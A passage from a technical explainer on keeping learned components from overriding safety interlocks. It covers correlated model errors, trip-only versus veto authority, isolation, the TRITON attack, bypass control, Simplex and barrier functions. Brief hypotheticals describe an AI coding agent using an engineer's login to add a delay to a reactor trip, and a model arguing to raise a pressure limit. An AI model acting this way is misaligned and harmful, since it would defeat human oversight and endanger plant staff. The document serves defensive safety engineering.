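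Researchers usually report the correlation ρ between two models' errors instead of the share with a common cause. For models with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the joint rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model has a 2% miss rate and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both models miss in 0.63% of cases, almost the same as before. This joint miss rate can never exceed the miss rate of the better model.

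### How often do separate models make the same mistake?

Separately trained image classifiers share many errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks with increasingly different data, designs and starting values. Even the most different ones had an error correlation of nearly 0.60. If the same correlation applied to the two checkers, they would jointly miss 1.2% of over-pressures, so the second would catch only about 40% of those the first missed. The researchers could train the correlation down to zero, but each network then became less accurate.

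Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs and makers differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

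These errors also limit how much people can learn from a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes from the average correlation between errors, which was 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. People's errors seem to be less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

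Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in pairing models from different families. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal values, the error correlation was 0.26 for mixed pairs and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates matter too, so a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one.

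### Why testing pairs is not enough

With three or more models, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and three models that are each wrong in two of them:

| | Model A is wrong in | Model B is wrong in | Model C is wrong in | All three are wrong in |
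|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of models | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Situation 1 (25%) |
| Second set of models | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None (0%) |

In both sets, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. Tests of single models and pairs would therefore give identical results for both sets, even though all the models are sometimes wrong at once in the first set and never in the second.

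Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and on 5.2% of the problems every model failed. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems, but it is a reason to measure joint failures directly rather than estimate them from pairs.

If any one model's objection lets the trip act, the relevant figure is how often all the models are wrong at once. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. Requiring unanimous agreement to cancel a trip could therefore be much safer than majority voting. It would also bring back more spurious trips, because one model's mistaken objection would be enough to let one through.

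These language-model tests used exam questions, forecasts and similar tasks, on which errors are common. They are strong evidence against assuming that errors are independent, but they don't show how strongly rare errors about a real hazard are correlated. Engineers would have to measure that correlation for their own system.

### Different sensors

A second model can't recover information that neither model receives. If a stuck valve and a failed transmitter produce the same pressure and temperature readings, any model that receives only those readings must give the same answer in both cases. A position sensor on the gas valve would show the difference. A second pressure gauge on its own connection to the vessel would do so more directly, by showing whether the pressure was really high.

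Gottschalk and colleagues tested this idea with three-dimensional digits, giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same digit as a simple imitation of different sensors. This reduced the correlation between errors more efficiently than varying the networks had, but the errors were still not independent. The experiment is only a rough guide to cameras and radar, because they respond to different physical properties, while the views all came from the same perfect digital object.

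Different sensors can still fail together. The golf cart had a laser scanner that could override the camera system if something came too close, partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the scanner sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance inaccurately, a problem Bloomfield and colleagues had not seen in simulation. In a plant, two different gauges may depend on the same clogged pipe or failed power supply, or the same technician may have calibrated both wrongly.

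A different sensor has a clear advantage over a second model with the same input. Engineers can list the pipes, cables and power supplies that two gauges share, then give each gauge its own. Finding a shortcut that two neural networks have both learned is much harder.

### What monitors can and can't justify

Monitors are useful when a false alarm does little harm. A monitor with trip-only authority can request an extra shutdown or slow a vehicle down. If it misses an error, the interlock still acts. Monitors can also pick out unusual recordings for engineers to label and add to the training data.

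A weak monitor can be good at detecting lasting changes because it can combine many inputs. Suppose it normally rejects 5% of the reactor's readings, but rejects 30% after a technician replaces a transmitter. A single rejection is weak evidence, but over a day the change is obvious, and engineers can take the checker out of service until they have tested it with the new transmitter.

Relying on a monitor to let the checker keep its veto is much harder to justify. Engineers would have to show that the monitor catches at least 97.5% of the checker's dangerous errors. By the same calculation as for demands on an interlock, showing this with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch all of 119 independent dangerous errors. The reactor has a real over-pressure every five years and the checker misjudges one in 50, so a dangerous error occurs about once in 250 years. Collecting 119 would take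 nearly 30,000 plant-years, about as long as proving the checker itself good enough. Simulation could supply the errors sooner, but only if the simulated faults mislead both the checker and the monitor in the same way as real ones.

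## What isolation stops a learned component overriding an interlock?

Engineers can't realistically show that the reactor's checker is good enough to be allowed to cancel trips, even with a monitor on it. They can instead build the plant so that the checker has no way to cancel a trip. A wrong "sensor fault" judgement then can't stop the trip, and engineers don't have to prove how rare such errors are.

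### Veto authority and trip-only authority

A learned component has veto authority if it can prevent or delay an interlock's action. It has trip-only authority if it can request extra shutdowns but can't prevent any. The same model can have either kind, depending on how engineers combine its output with the interlock's:

veto: shut down = (pressure above limit) AND NOT (model outputs "safe")

trip-only: shut down = (pressure above limit) OR (model outputs "hazard")

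Let p be the probability that the interlock fails on a demand, and q the probability that the model misses the hazard. With a veto, the protection fails if either of them is wrong. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never smaller than the chance of the likelier one, and never greater than the sum:

max(p, q) ≤ PFD with a veto ≤ p + q

With trip-only authority, the protection fails only if the interlock and the model are both wrong on the same demand. The chance that two things both happen is never greater than the chance of the rarer one:

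PFD with trip-only authority ≤ min(p, q)

Neither result assumes that the two errors are independent, which helps because correlations between rare errors are hard to measure. The table applies both results to the reactor, with p = 0.0005, q = 0.02 and one real over-pressure every five years.

| Arrangement | PFD | SIL band of the trip | Unprotected over-pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock alone | 0.0005 | 3 | One in 10,000 years |
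| Model with a veto | 0.02 to 0.0205 | 1 | One in 244 to 250 years |
| Model with trip-only authority | At most 0.0005 | 3 or better | At most one in 10,000 years |

Improving the interlock can't make up for the veto, because the reactor would still have a PFD of 0.02 even if the trip itself never failed.

Under trip-only authority, the model's quality affects only how much it helps. A model that outputs "safe" every hour leaves the PFD at 0.0005. If the model's misses were independent of the trip's, the PFD would fall to 0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, but engineers shouldn't claim this improvement without evidence of independence. If the model misses every over-pressure that the trip misses, the PFD doesn't improve.

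The result for trip-only authority assumes that adding the model leaves p unchanged. Isolation therefore has to stop the model from slowing the trip down or corrupting its memory, which could happen if both ran on the same computer. Either fault would raise p, even though the logic diagram would still show an OR.

### The price is more shutdowns

A model that can only trip the reactor can't prevent the two spurious trips a year that faulty transmitters cause, and it adds spurious trips of its own. Suppose it gives one judgement an hour and wrongly outputs "hazard" in one normal hour out of 1,000. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would cause about nine spurious trips. To add no more than one a year, it would need a false alarm rate below about one in 8,760.

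Engineers can reach such a rate by raising the alarm threshold. The model then catches fewer hazards, which is acceptable because the pressure trip still acts on those it misses. They can also connect the model to a milder action, such as reducing the gas flow, and leave full shutdown to the trip.

Extra shutdowns can be dangerous as well as expensive. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that stopping a robot partway through an action can create new risks. For example, a robot arm might stop while holding a heavy part over a walkway. Trip-only authority is therefore safest where the interlock's safe state really is safe at any moment, and designers have to check this before they let a model request extra shutdowns.

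The original checker could still save the plant money if engineers ran it after the trip instead of before. The reactor would shut down whenever the pressure reading crossed the limit, and the checker would then suggest which transmitter to inspect first. Each shutdown would still interrupt production, but for less time. Staff must still confirm the fault with a separate gauge before restarting, because a wrong "sensor fault" diagnosis could lead them to restart the reactor while the pressure is really too high.

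### Building the rule into the wiring

An electrical circuit can enforce trip-only authority without any software. Suppose a spring closes the reactor's shut-off valve unless a current holds it open. The current passes through two switches in series, one controlled by the pressure trip and one by the model. Opening either switch interrupts the current and closes the valve. If the trip's switch is open, the model cannot restore the current with its own switch.

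If an electrician wired the same two switches in parallel, current could flow through either one. The trip's switch would open at high pressure, but the valve would stay open as long as the model's switch was closed, so the model could veto the trip. Both arrangements use the same parts, so a reviewer has to check the wiring to tell them apart.

Isolation is also much easier to test than a model's accuracy. Staff can force the model's output to "safe, 1.00", raise the pressure signal and check that the valve closes in time. They can repeat the test with the model's computer overloaded, crashed or unplugged. These tests don't require a real over-pressure, whereas showing that the checker is accurate enough to have a veto would take about 6,000 of them. The tests cover only the connections that staff know about, so staff need to compare the wiring and the running program with the approved design.

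### What has to be separate

The eight override routes described earlier all depend on something the model and the interlock share, or on a person who can change the interlock. For each thing the model and the interlock might share in the reactor, the table gives a failure and a way to prevent it.

| Shared item | How sharing can defeat the trip | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The pipe to the only pressure transmitter clogs, so a learned controller keeps adding gas and the trip receives a normal reading | Separate transmitter for the trip, on its own connection to the vessel |
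| Processor and memory | The model takes up the processor's time or overwrites the stored pressure limit | Separate safety controller |
| Power | A voltage surge from the model's computer damages the trip's logic | Separate, electrically isolated supplies, and a valve that closes when power fails |
| Network | Heavy traffic from the model delays the signal to the valve | Dedicated wires from the transmitter to the logic and on to the valve |
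| Final actuator | The gas supply valve sticks open, and the trip has no other way to stop the gas | Separate shut-off valve for the trip |
| Limits and mode settings | The model selects "start-up" during normal production, which raises the limit | Write-protected limits, and a mode that depends on a key switch or fixed sensors |
| Maintenance access | An AI coding agent uses an engineer's login to add a delay | Physical key that someone must turn before the controller accepts changes |
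| People who approve changes | The team that wants fewer shutdowns approves its own change | Reviewer who doesn't answer to that team |

Complete separation isn't always possible. A car has one set of brakes, so a learned driving system and emergency braking have to share them. The equivalent of trip-only authority is a brake controller that applies whichever braking command is stronger, a rule the Volvo in the Uber crash lacked. The driving system can then brake harder than the emergency system but can't release the brakes while the emergency system is applying them.

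### Independence and freedom from interference

IEC 61508, the IEC's general functional safety standard, requires sufficient independence between safety functions and other functions. If one system carries out both, engineers must develop all of it to the safety standard unless they can show that a failure of the other functions won't cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The chance of such a linked failure has to be low compared with the failure target for the safety function. For the reactor's trip, a linked failure on one demand in 1,000 would be too frequent, because it would triple the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

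Morikawa and Matsubara describe how to apply this to a learned component and the mechanism that guards against its mistakes. Engineers analyse the whole system for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. Once they have removed the causes of these failures, they can treat the learned component as having no safety role, but the guarding mechanism has to meet the SIL that the learned component would otherwise have needed.

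ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, also defines freedom from interference, which covers only cascading failures. For software, engineers consider whether one program can delay another, corrupt its memory or disrupt the messages it exchanges. They might give each program a guaranteed share of processor time, block it from writing to the other's memory, and number the messages so the receiver can detect a missing one.

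Two programs on one computer can be free from interference without being independent, because the same power supply could fail and stop both. The model's job determines which property the reactor needs. If the model only requests extra trips, freedom from interference is enough to keep the PFD at 0.0005 or below. A common cause that disables both the model and the interlock leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the model.

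If a learned component controls the reactor, engineers need to make the trip fully independent of it. Without that independence, a clog in a shared pipe could make the controller raise the pressure and also hide the rise from the trip. The trip would then fail on the demands that the controller creates, and the 0.0005 would no longer apply to them.

The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted gives designers an incentive to isolate learned components. Its usage level D covers AI that is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". One way to segregate the AI is with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. At this level, engineers can apply existing safety standards to the system, whatever kind of AI it contains. The AI may even keep learning while in use, which the report's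 classification allows at no other level. A model that requests extra trips falls under level C, since it can affect the safety function indirectly.

A hypervisor provides weaker isolation than a separate controller because both virtual machines still depend on the same processor and power supply. It is more suitable for a model that only displays information than for one that controls pressure.

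### A separate safety system that attackers could rewrite

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers were specialised equipment used only to shut the plant down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers reached the safety system through the company's office and plant networks and installed software that gave them control of it. No learned component was involved, but the attack shows that a controller on separate hardware may still accept changes from outside.

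The plant survived because bugs in the attackers' software caused a fault. Several controllers detected it, and the plant went to its safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then discovered the attack. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers wanted the safety systems to stop protecting the plant while appearing to work normally, and it reports two automatic emergency shutdowns. These allegations come from an indictment, not a trial.

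The controllers had a physical key switch that could have prevented the change, because they don't permit changes to their program when the switch is in the "run" position. Dragos, an industrial security company, found in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the switch was in the "program" position while the plant was running. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network, against best practice.

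The controller's redundancy did not protect against a changed program. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, so two working processors could outvote a broken one. If someone replaces the program on all three, they will produce the same wrong result and the vote will not catch it.

A change to a safety program may also go unnoticed for a long time. US investigators cited by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) explained that a weakened safety system won't disrupt a process that is running normally, because it doesn't control the process. Harm occurs only if something also goes wrong in the process.

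If the key were left in the "program" position, an AI coding agent could also add its well-meant 60-second delay to the reactor's trip. Turning the key to "run" blocks changes from both the attacker and the agent, and nobody has to tell a good change from a bad one.

### Letting data out without letting commands in

A learned component needs readings from the plant, and the best ones may come from the safety system. Dragos describes several ways to connect a safety system to the control network. The table lists them and adds what each one lets through.

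| Connection | What can reach the safety controller | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Any command, including changes to its program | An attacker on the control network can attack the safety system directly |
| Read-only firewall | Requests for data, unless the firewall has a weakness | Engineers must go to the safety workstation to change the program |
| One-way link | Nothing | The sender can't find out whether data arrived |
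| Completely separate network | Nothing from the control network | The control system can't use the safety sensors' readings |

Companies often choose the shared network because it saves wiring and support costs and makes it easy to show safety readings on the operators' screens. The firewall's disadvantage is small by comparison, since engineers should rarely need to change a safety program.

A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware that can send data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. The FBI recommends this kind of link for any application that needs data from a safety system. CISA advises plants to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the plant's network.

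For the reactor, engineers could combine a one-way link with the two switches in series. The link would carry readings out to the model. The only path back would be the pair of wires to the model's switch, which can only request a shutdown. A language model connected this way could produce a persuasive argument for raising the pressure limit, but it could not change the limit.

The arrangement also limits what a compromised model can do. An attacker who took over the model could shut the reactor down repeatedly, which would be costly and might push managers to disconnect the model. The model's switch needs its own bypass so that managers can do this without touching the pressure trip.

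### Who can change the interlock?

Cables and firewalls can't stop an engineer from carrying out a model's advice by hand, so the remaining protection is to control who can open the cabinet, turn the key and approve a new program.

The FBI advises companies to keep safety controllers in locked cabinets, set formal procedures for changing the position of the key switch, and regularly check where the keys are. It also advises them never to connect the workstation that programs the controllers to any network except the safety network, and to scan any USB drive before using it on that workstation. It recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in the "program" position. The equipment maker's instructions, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeats, add that staff should remove the key and store it securely.

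These measures would also help guard against mistakes by a well-meaning engineer using an AI assistant. The assistant can draft a change to the trip's program on an ordinary computer, but someone has to carry the file to the safety workstation and ask for the key, which gives a second person a chance to look at the change.

The second person is useful only if they are free to refuse. A production manager whose bonus depends on fewer shutdowns is a poor choice to approve a longer trip delay. For this reason, ISO 26262 includes organisational separation in its definition of independence, so the people who check a piece of safety work should not depend on the people who produced it.

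The reviewer also needs more than an AI-written summary, because one such as "filters out noise from the pressure signal" could describe a harmless change or a dangerous one. The reviewer should compare the old and new programs line by line, calculate how far the pressure could rise during any added delay, and have staff measure the trip's response time after the change. If two people approve a change after reading the same AI summary, their approvals are not independent.

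### When can staff bypass a trip?

Plants can't ban bypasses altogether, because technicians have to replace transmitters and some trips would prevent a plant from starting. For example, a trip that stops a pump when its outlet pressure is low would stop it at every start, because the pressure is low for the first few seconds.

During a bypass the trip's PFD is 1. If staff bypass it for a fraction f of the year, its average PFD is approximately

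p + f

The reactor's trip has a PFD of 0.0005, and SIL 3 requires a PFD below 0.001. The trip can therefore be bypassed for about 4.4 hours a year, or 0.0005 of the year, before it reaches that limit. A single eight-hour bypass would raise the year's average PFD to 0.0014, which is in the SIL 2 band.

This calculation assumes that a real over-pressure is no more likely during the bypass than at any other time. That is reasonable for planned maintenance, but badly wrong if an operator turns the bypass key because the pressure reading is high. About one high reading in 11 at the reactor is real, so an operator who uses the bypass then has a 9% chance of removing the protection during a real over-pressure.

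A safe bypass therefore starts from conditions that engineers fixed in advance, while nobody was under pressure to keep the plant running. For replacing the reactor's transmitter, the rule might be:

bypass allowed = (manual gas valve locked shut) AND (second gauge below 5 bar) AND (supervisor's key turned)

The model can suggest that a transmitter needs replacing, but its output isn't one of the conditions for starting the bypass. Those conditions depend on the valve, the gauge and the supervisor. For the pump, the condition is a timer that disables the low-pressure check for the first ten seconds after the motor starts.

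The bypass also needs a timer that restores the trip automatically, because otherwise the trip stays off until somebody remembers to restore it. If the job takes longer than the timer allows, the supervisor has to approve an extension and check the conditions again.

Someone other than the person asking for the bypass should confirm the conditions using an instrument that the model did not use. During the work, an operator can watch the second gauge with a hand on the manual shutdown button. If the operator fails to act one time in ten, as HSE assumes, each hour of bypass adds a tenth as much to the average PFD, so the yearly bypass allowance rises from 4.4 hours to about 44.

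Staff should record who asked for each interlock bypass, who approved it, when it began and ended, and what the gauges showed. CISA advises plants to log AI decisions under a separate identity from those of ordinary users and machines. If an operator acted on a model's advice, the record should include that advice, so that investigators can later check how often the model recommended bypasses and how often it was right.

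Could the checker cancel trips automatically if a second gauge had to agree? The rule would be:

cancel trip = (checker outputs "sensor fault") AND (second gauge shows normal pressure)

A wrong cancellation now requires both the checker and the second gauge to be wrong. If the second gauge shows normal pressure in 0.0003 of real over-pressures, the total PFD is at most 0.0005 + 0.0003 = 0.0008, still in the SIL 3 band. The 0.0003 comes entirely from the gauge, so the limit of 0.0008 would still hold if the engineers removed the checker from the rule. The checker therefore adds complexity but no protection that they could claim, and the rule is now a version of the sensor voting that plants used before machine learning.

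### Learned control of data-centre cooling

Google's data centres show how a learned component can do useful work inside fixed limits. Since 2018, a learned system has directly controlled the cooling in several of them. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe the cycle, which repeats every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud.
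2. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards settings in which it has low confidence, and any that break a list of limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining settings to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

The final check matters most for isolation because it runs on site, in a different system from the one that chose the settings. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules.

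Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than the equipment could handle, which gave up some savings. Cooling still became about 12% more efficient at launch and about 30% after nine months, so a learned controller can be useful without the power to change its own limits. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings reported by different operators are not always comparable, but this conclusion does not depend on comparing them. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a similar system at Equinix, in which a model makes small changes to airflow and guardrails keep its recommendations within safe operating ranges.

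A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail about what the limits can guarantee. It describes a learned system that ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The system alternated with the ordinary controller, usually a day at a time, for three months at each site, and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

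The model had to respect 59 limits on its commands, such as the range of temperatures it could request. Software can guarantee such limits by removing forbidden commands before the model chooses. Another 24 limits applied to future readings, such as the resulting water temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also distinguishes a system's own actions, which it can guarantee, from later sensor readings, which it can only predict.

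Luo and colleagues made these predictions with an ensemble of networks and added a margin for disagreement among them. Suppose the water must stay below 7 °C. If the networks predict 6.5 °C on average with a spread of 0.4 °C, and the margin is twice the spread, the system uses 6.5 + 0.8 = 7.3 °C and rejects the command. The readings still broke the limits at times, about as often as under the ordinary controller. Some of the limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

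The ordinary controller had always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so its records contained little variety in commands. Networks trained on those records often ignored the proposed command and predicted the outcome from the current conditions alone. Their average error was still low, so such a network would pass an ordinary accuracy test and yet be unable to distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one. The researchers discovered the problem by changing the commands and checking whether the predictions changed as an expert would expect.

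At the reactor, a learned prediction that the pressure will stay below the limit can help a controller choose its settings, but it can't replace a trip that measures the pressure. The trip's limit must also allow for the time the trip takes to act. If the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a second and the shut-off valve takes two seconds to close, the limit must be at least 1 bar below the pressure that would damage the vessel. The Bureau of Indian Standards says that simple limits on a controller's output are usually inadequate for systems that respond slowly, because such a system can already be heading for danger when the output reaches its limit. If the limits are very tight, the model ends up imitating the limiter, and there is no reason to have the model.

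The published accounts of Google's system come from the company and don't include how many times the local check rejected a setting. They are good evidence that the arrangement is practical and profitable, but only weak evidence of how often it prevents an accident. The stakes are also lower than in a reactor, since a bad setting might overheat some servers or make a building uncomfortable. A reactor would need a separate interlock with a rated PFD behind the software limits.

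Even perfect isolation leaves a learned controller one way to make the plant less safe, which is to cause more demands. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives AI that changes the demand rate as an example of an indirect effect on a safety function. Suppose a new controller saves energy by running the reactor closer to its pressure limit, and real over-pressures reach the trip twice a year instead of once in five years. If the trip still fails on 0.0005 of demands, unprotected over-pressures become ten times as frequent:

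2 demands per year × 0.0005 = 0.001 per year, or one in 1,000 years

The trip works as well as before, and every command was within its limits. Staff would notice the change only if they counted real demands on the trip and compared the count with the rate assumed in the safety analysis. At two demands a year, the usual SIL bands for PFD would also not apply, so the engineers would have to reassess the trip.

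## What if no simple interlock can recognise the hazard?

The reactor is an easy case because a gauge can measure its hazard directly. No gauge can detect that a child is about to step out from behind a van. Only a person or a learned component can make that judgement, so a car has no exact equivalent of the pressure trip. Engineers have used fixed rules about quantities they can measure, such as distance and speed, to limit what a learned controller can do. These rules can fail if the measurements are wrong, and in a car the measurements often come from another learned component.

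### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can prove it safe. A simple controller does the job badly or not at all, but engineers have proved that it can keep the system safe. A switching rule determines which of the two is in charge. In a car, the advanced controller could be a learned driving system, and the simple one might only brake in a straight line. Several times a second, the car goes through these steps:

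1. The learned system proposes a command, such as "hold 20 m/s".
2. A monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time if it followed that command until the next check.
3. If it could, the command passes through unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

The system has to switch to the simple controller while braking can still work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. It hasn't crashed yet, but no controller could save it. The switching rule must therefore keep the car within a "safe set", which contains only the situations from which the simple controller can still prevent a crash.

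Designers also need a rule for handing control back. If the learned system regains control as soon as the car is back in the safe set, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers. A latched design avoids this by keeping the simple controller in control until a further condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, a family of designs in which a trusted mechanism checks each command from an untrusted controller and replaces or adjusts the unsafe ones. The controller can be a neural network or a person, because the mechanism uses only the command and the machine's state. Developers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, whereas if they retrained the reactor's checker, they would have to start its tests again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers using run-time assurance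 still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

A safety cage is a fixed boundary that a machine may not cross. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays in a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems measure the aircraft's position and turn it back at the edge. If engineers have drawn the boundary to keep the aircraft away from people on the ground, nothing on board has to recognise them.

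### A braking rule for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes act 0.5 seconds after the command, and they slow it by 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it needs for braking:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 m

A fixed rule can therefore apply the brakes whenever the measured gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 43 m. Like the reactor's pressure trip, this rule has a quantity to measure, a limit and an action. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 m between checks, so the limit should be about 45 m.

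### Control barrier functions

A rule that does nothing at 44 m and brakes fully at 42 m is uncomfortable. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers first define a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, a natural choice is the distance to spare:

h = measured gap − stopping distance

The car must then obey the barrier condition, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, give in a more general form:

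rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin may shrink no faster than γ times what is left of it, so when none is left it may not shrink at all. If γ is 0.5 per second and the margin shrinks as fast as the condition allows, a 40 m margin falls to about 15 m after two seconds and about 5 m after four, but never reaches zero.

The table applies the condition to the car at 20 m/s. For simplicity, the calculation treats braking as immediate and keeps the 10 m allowed for the delay as a reserve.

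| Measured gap | Margin h | Fastest permitted fall in h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | Accelerate at up to 2.6 m/s² |
| 83 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | Hold its speed |
| 63 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | Brake at 2.6 m/s² or more |
| 43 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Brake at 5.2 m/s² or more |

At each moment, the software picks the permitted command closest to the one the learned system proposed. Ames and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and performance as a soft one, so a cruise control gives up its chosen speed when keeping a safe gap requires it. Some earlier methods did not let the margin shrink at all, which would force this car to brake at 5.2 m/s² for an obstacle a kilometre away.

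Ames and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition stays in that set. The car can satisfy the condition only if its brakes are strong enough. Here the condition requires at most 5.2 m/s² of braking at 20 m/s and the brakes can deliver 6 m/s², but on ice they could not deliver enough.

### When the gap comes from learned perception

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing 30 m ahead and a lorry is parked 120 m ahead. The car's learned detector finds the lorry but misses the pedestrian, so the rule receives a gap of 120 m. It calculates a margin of 77 m, which would be correct if the pedestrian weren't there. The barrier condition therefore allows the car to accelerate, and nothing applies the brakes.

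The same problem arises when a learned pressure estimate feeds the reactor's trip. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 throughout the approach, the braking rule fails on at least one such demand in 1,000, even if every line of it has been proved correct. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can verify such a guard but can't vouch for the protection it gives. They find this weakness in several published proposals for driverless cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules that uses the same picture of the surroundings as the driving system it checks.

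A fixed rule also covers only the hazard its designers wrote down. For example, a car can keep a safe gap to the vehicle in front while following it into a closed lane. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles whose higher-level software gave faulty commands, and found that checks on a vehicle's immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its task. A small trial with a learned controller that chose lanes and speeds led to the same conclusion.

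### Measuring the gap directly

Radar and lidar measure distance from reflected radio waves or laser light, so a braking rule can use the distance to an obstacle without a neural network and without identifying the obstacle. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built such a system for driverless cars. A conventional program looks for obstacles in the lidar data and compares them with the objects the learned driving software has detected. If the learned software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the system brakes.

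The conventional program uses the geometry of lidar points to detect obstacles. Points from a flat road lie along a nearly level line, while points from two neighbouring beams that hit an upright surface lie one above the other. The program reports an obstacle where the slope between points changes by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can therefore calculate the minimum height at which the program will always detect an obstacle at a given distance, which they can't do for a neural network.

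That distance sets a maximum speed. If the program can guarantee detection at distance D, the brakes slow the car at rate b and the delay is T, then rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives

v = √((bT)² + 2bD) − bT

Bansal and colleagues obtained a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, with the rear of an ordinary car as the obstacle, braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. This implies guaranteed detection at about 21 m. The car in the earlier example has weaker brakes and a longer delay, so the same detection distance would limit it to about 13 m/s.

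The researchers tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as missed, but the researchers inspected each case and concluded that the program had missed none. In 153 cases the human-made label was larger than the obstacle or misplaced, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into several pieces.

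Those 7,565 detections are not independent, because the same vehicles appear in many successive recordings, so they do not support the miss rate below about 0.0004 that independent detections would. The researchers also judged the disputed cases themselves, and left out obstacles too close to the car for the lidar to detect the road in front of them.

They then ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In a third of these, they made the learned software miss the vehicle. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the start. Above that speed, the car whose software missed the vehicle crashed more often than the one that braked from the start. The 17.71 m/s limit is based on a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety software took about 0.05 seconds in the worst case. Using the longer delay lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

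The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a child who runs into the road. Fog also shortens the lidar's range. By design, the system does not intervene if the learned software has detected the obstacle, even if the car is about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues chose this because hitting a deer may be better than causing a collision with other traffic by swerving or braking. But Uber's software in Tempe had detected the woman and misjudged where she was going, and this design might not have corrected that mistake.

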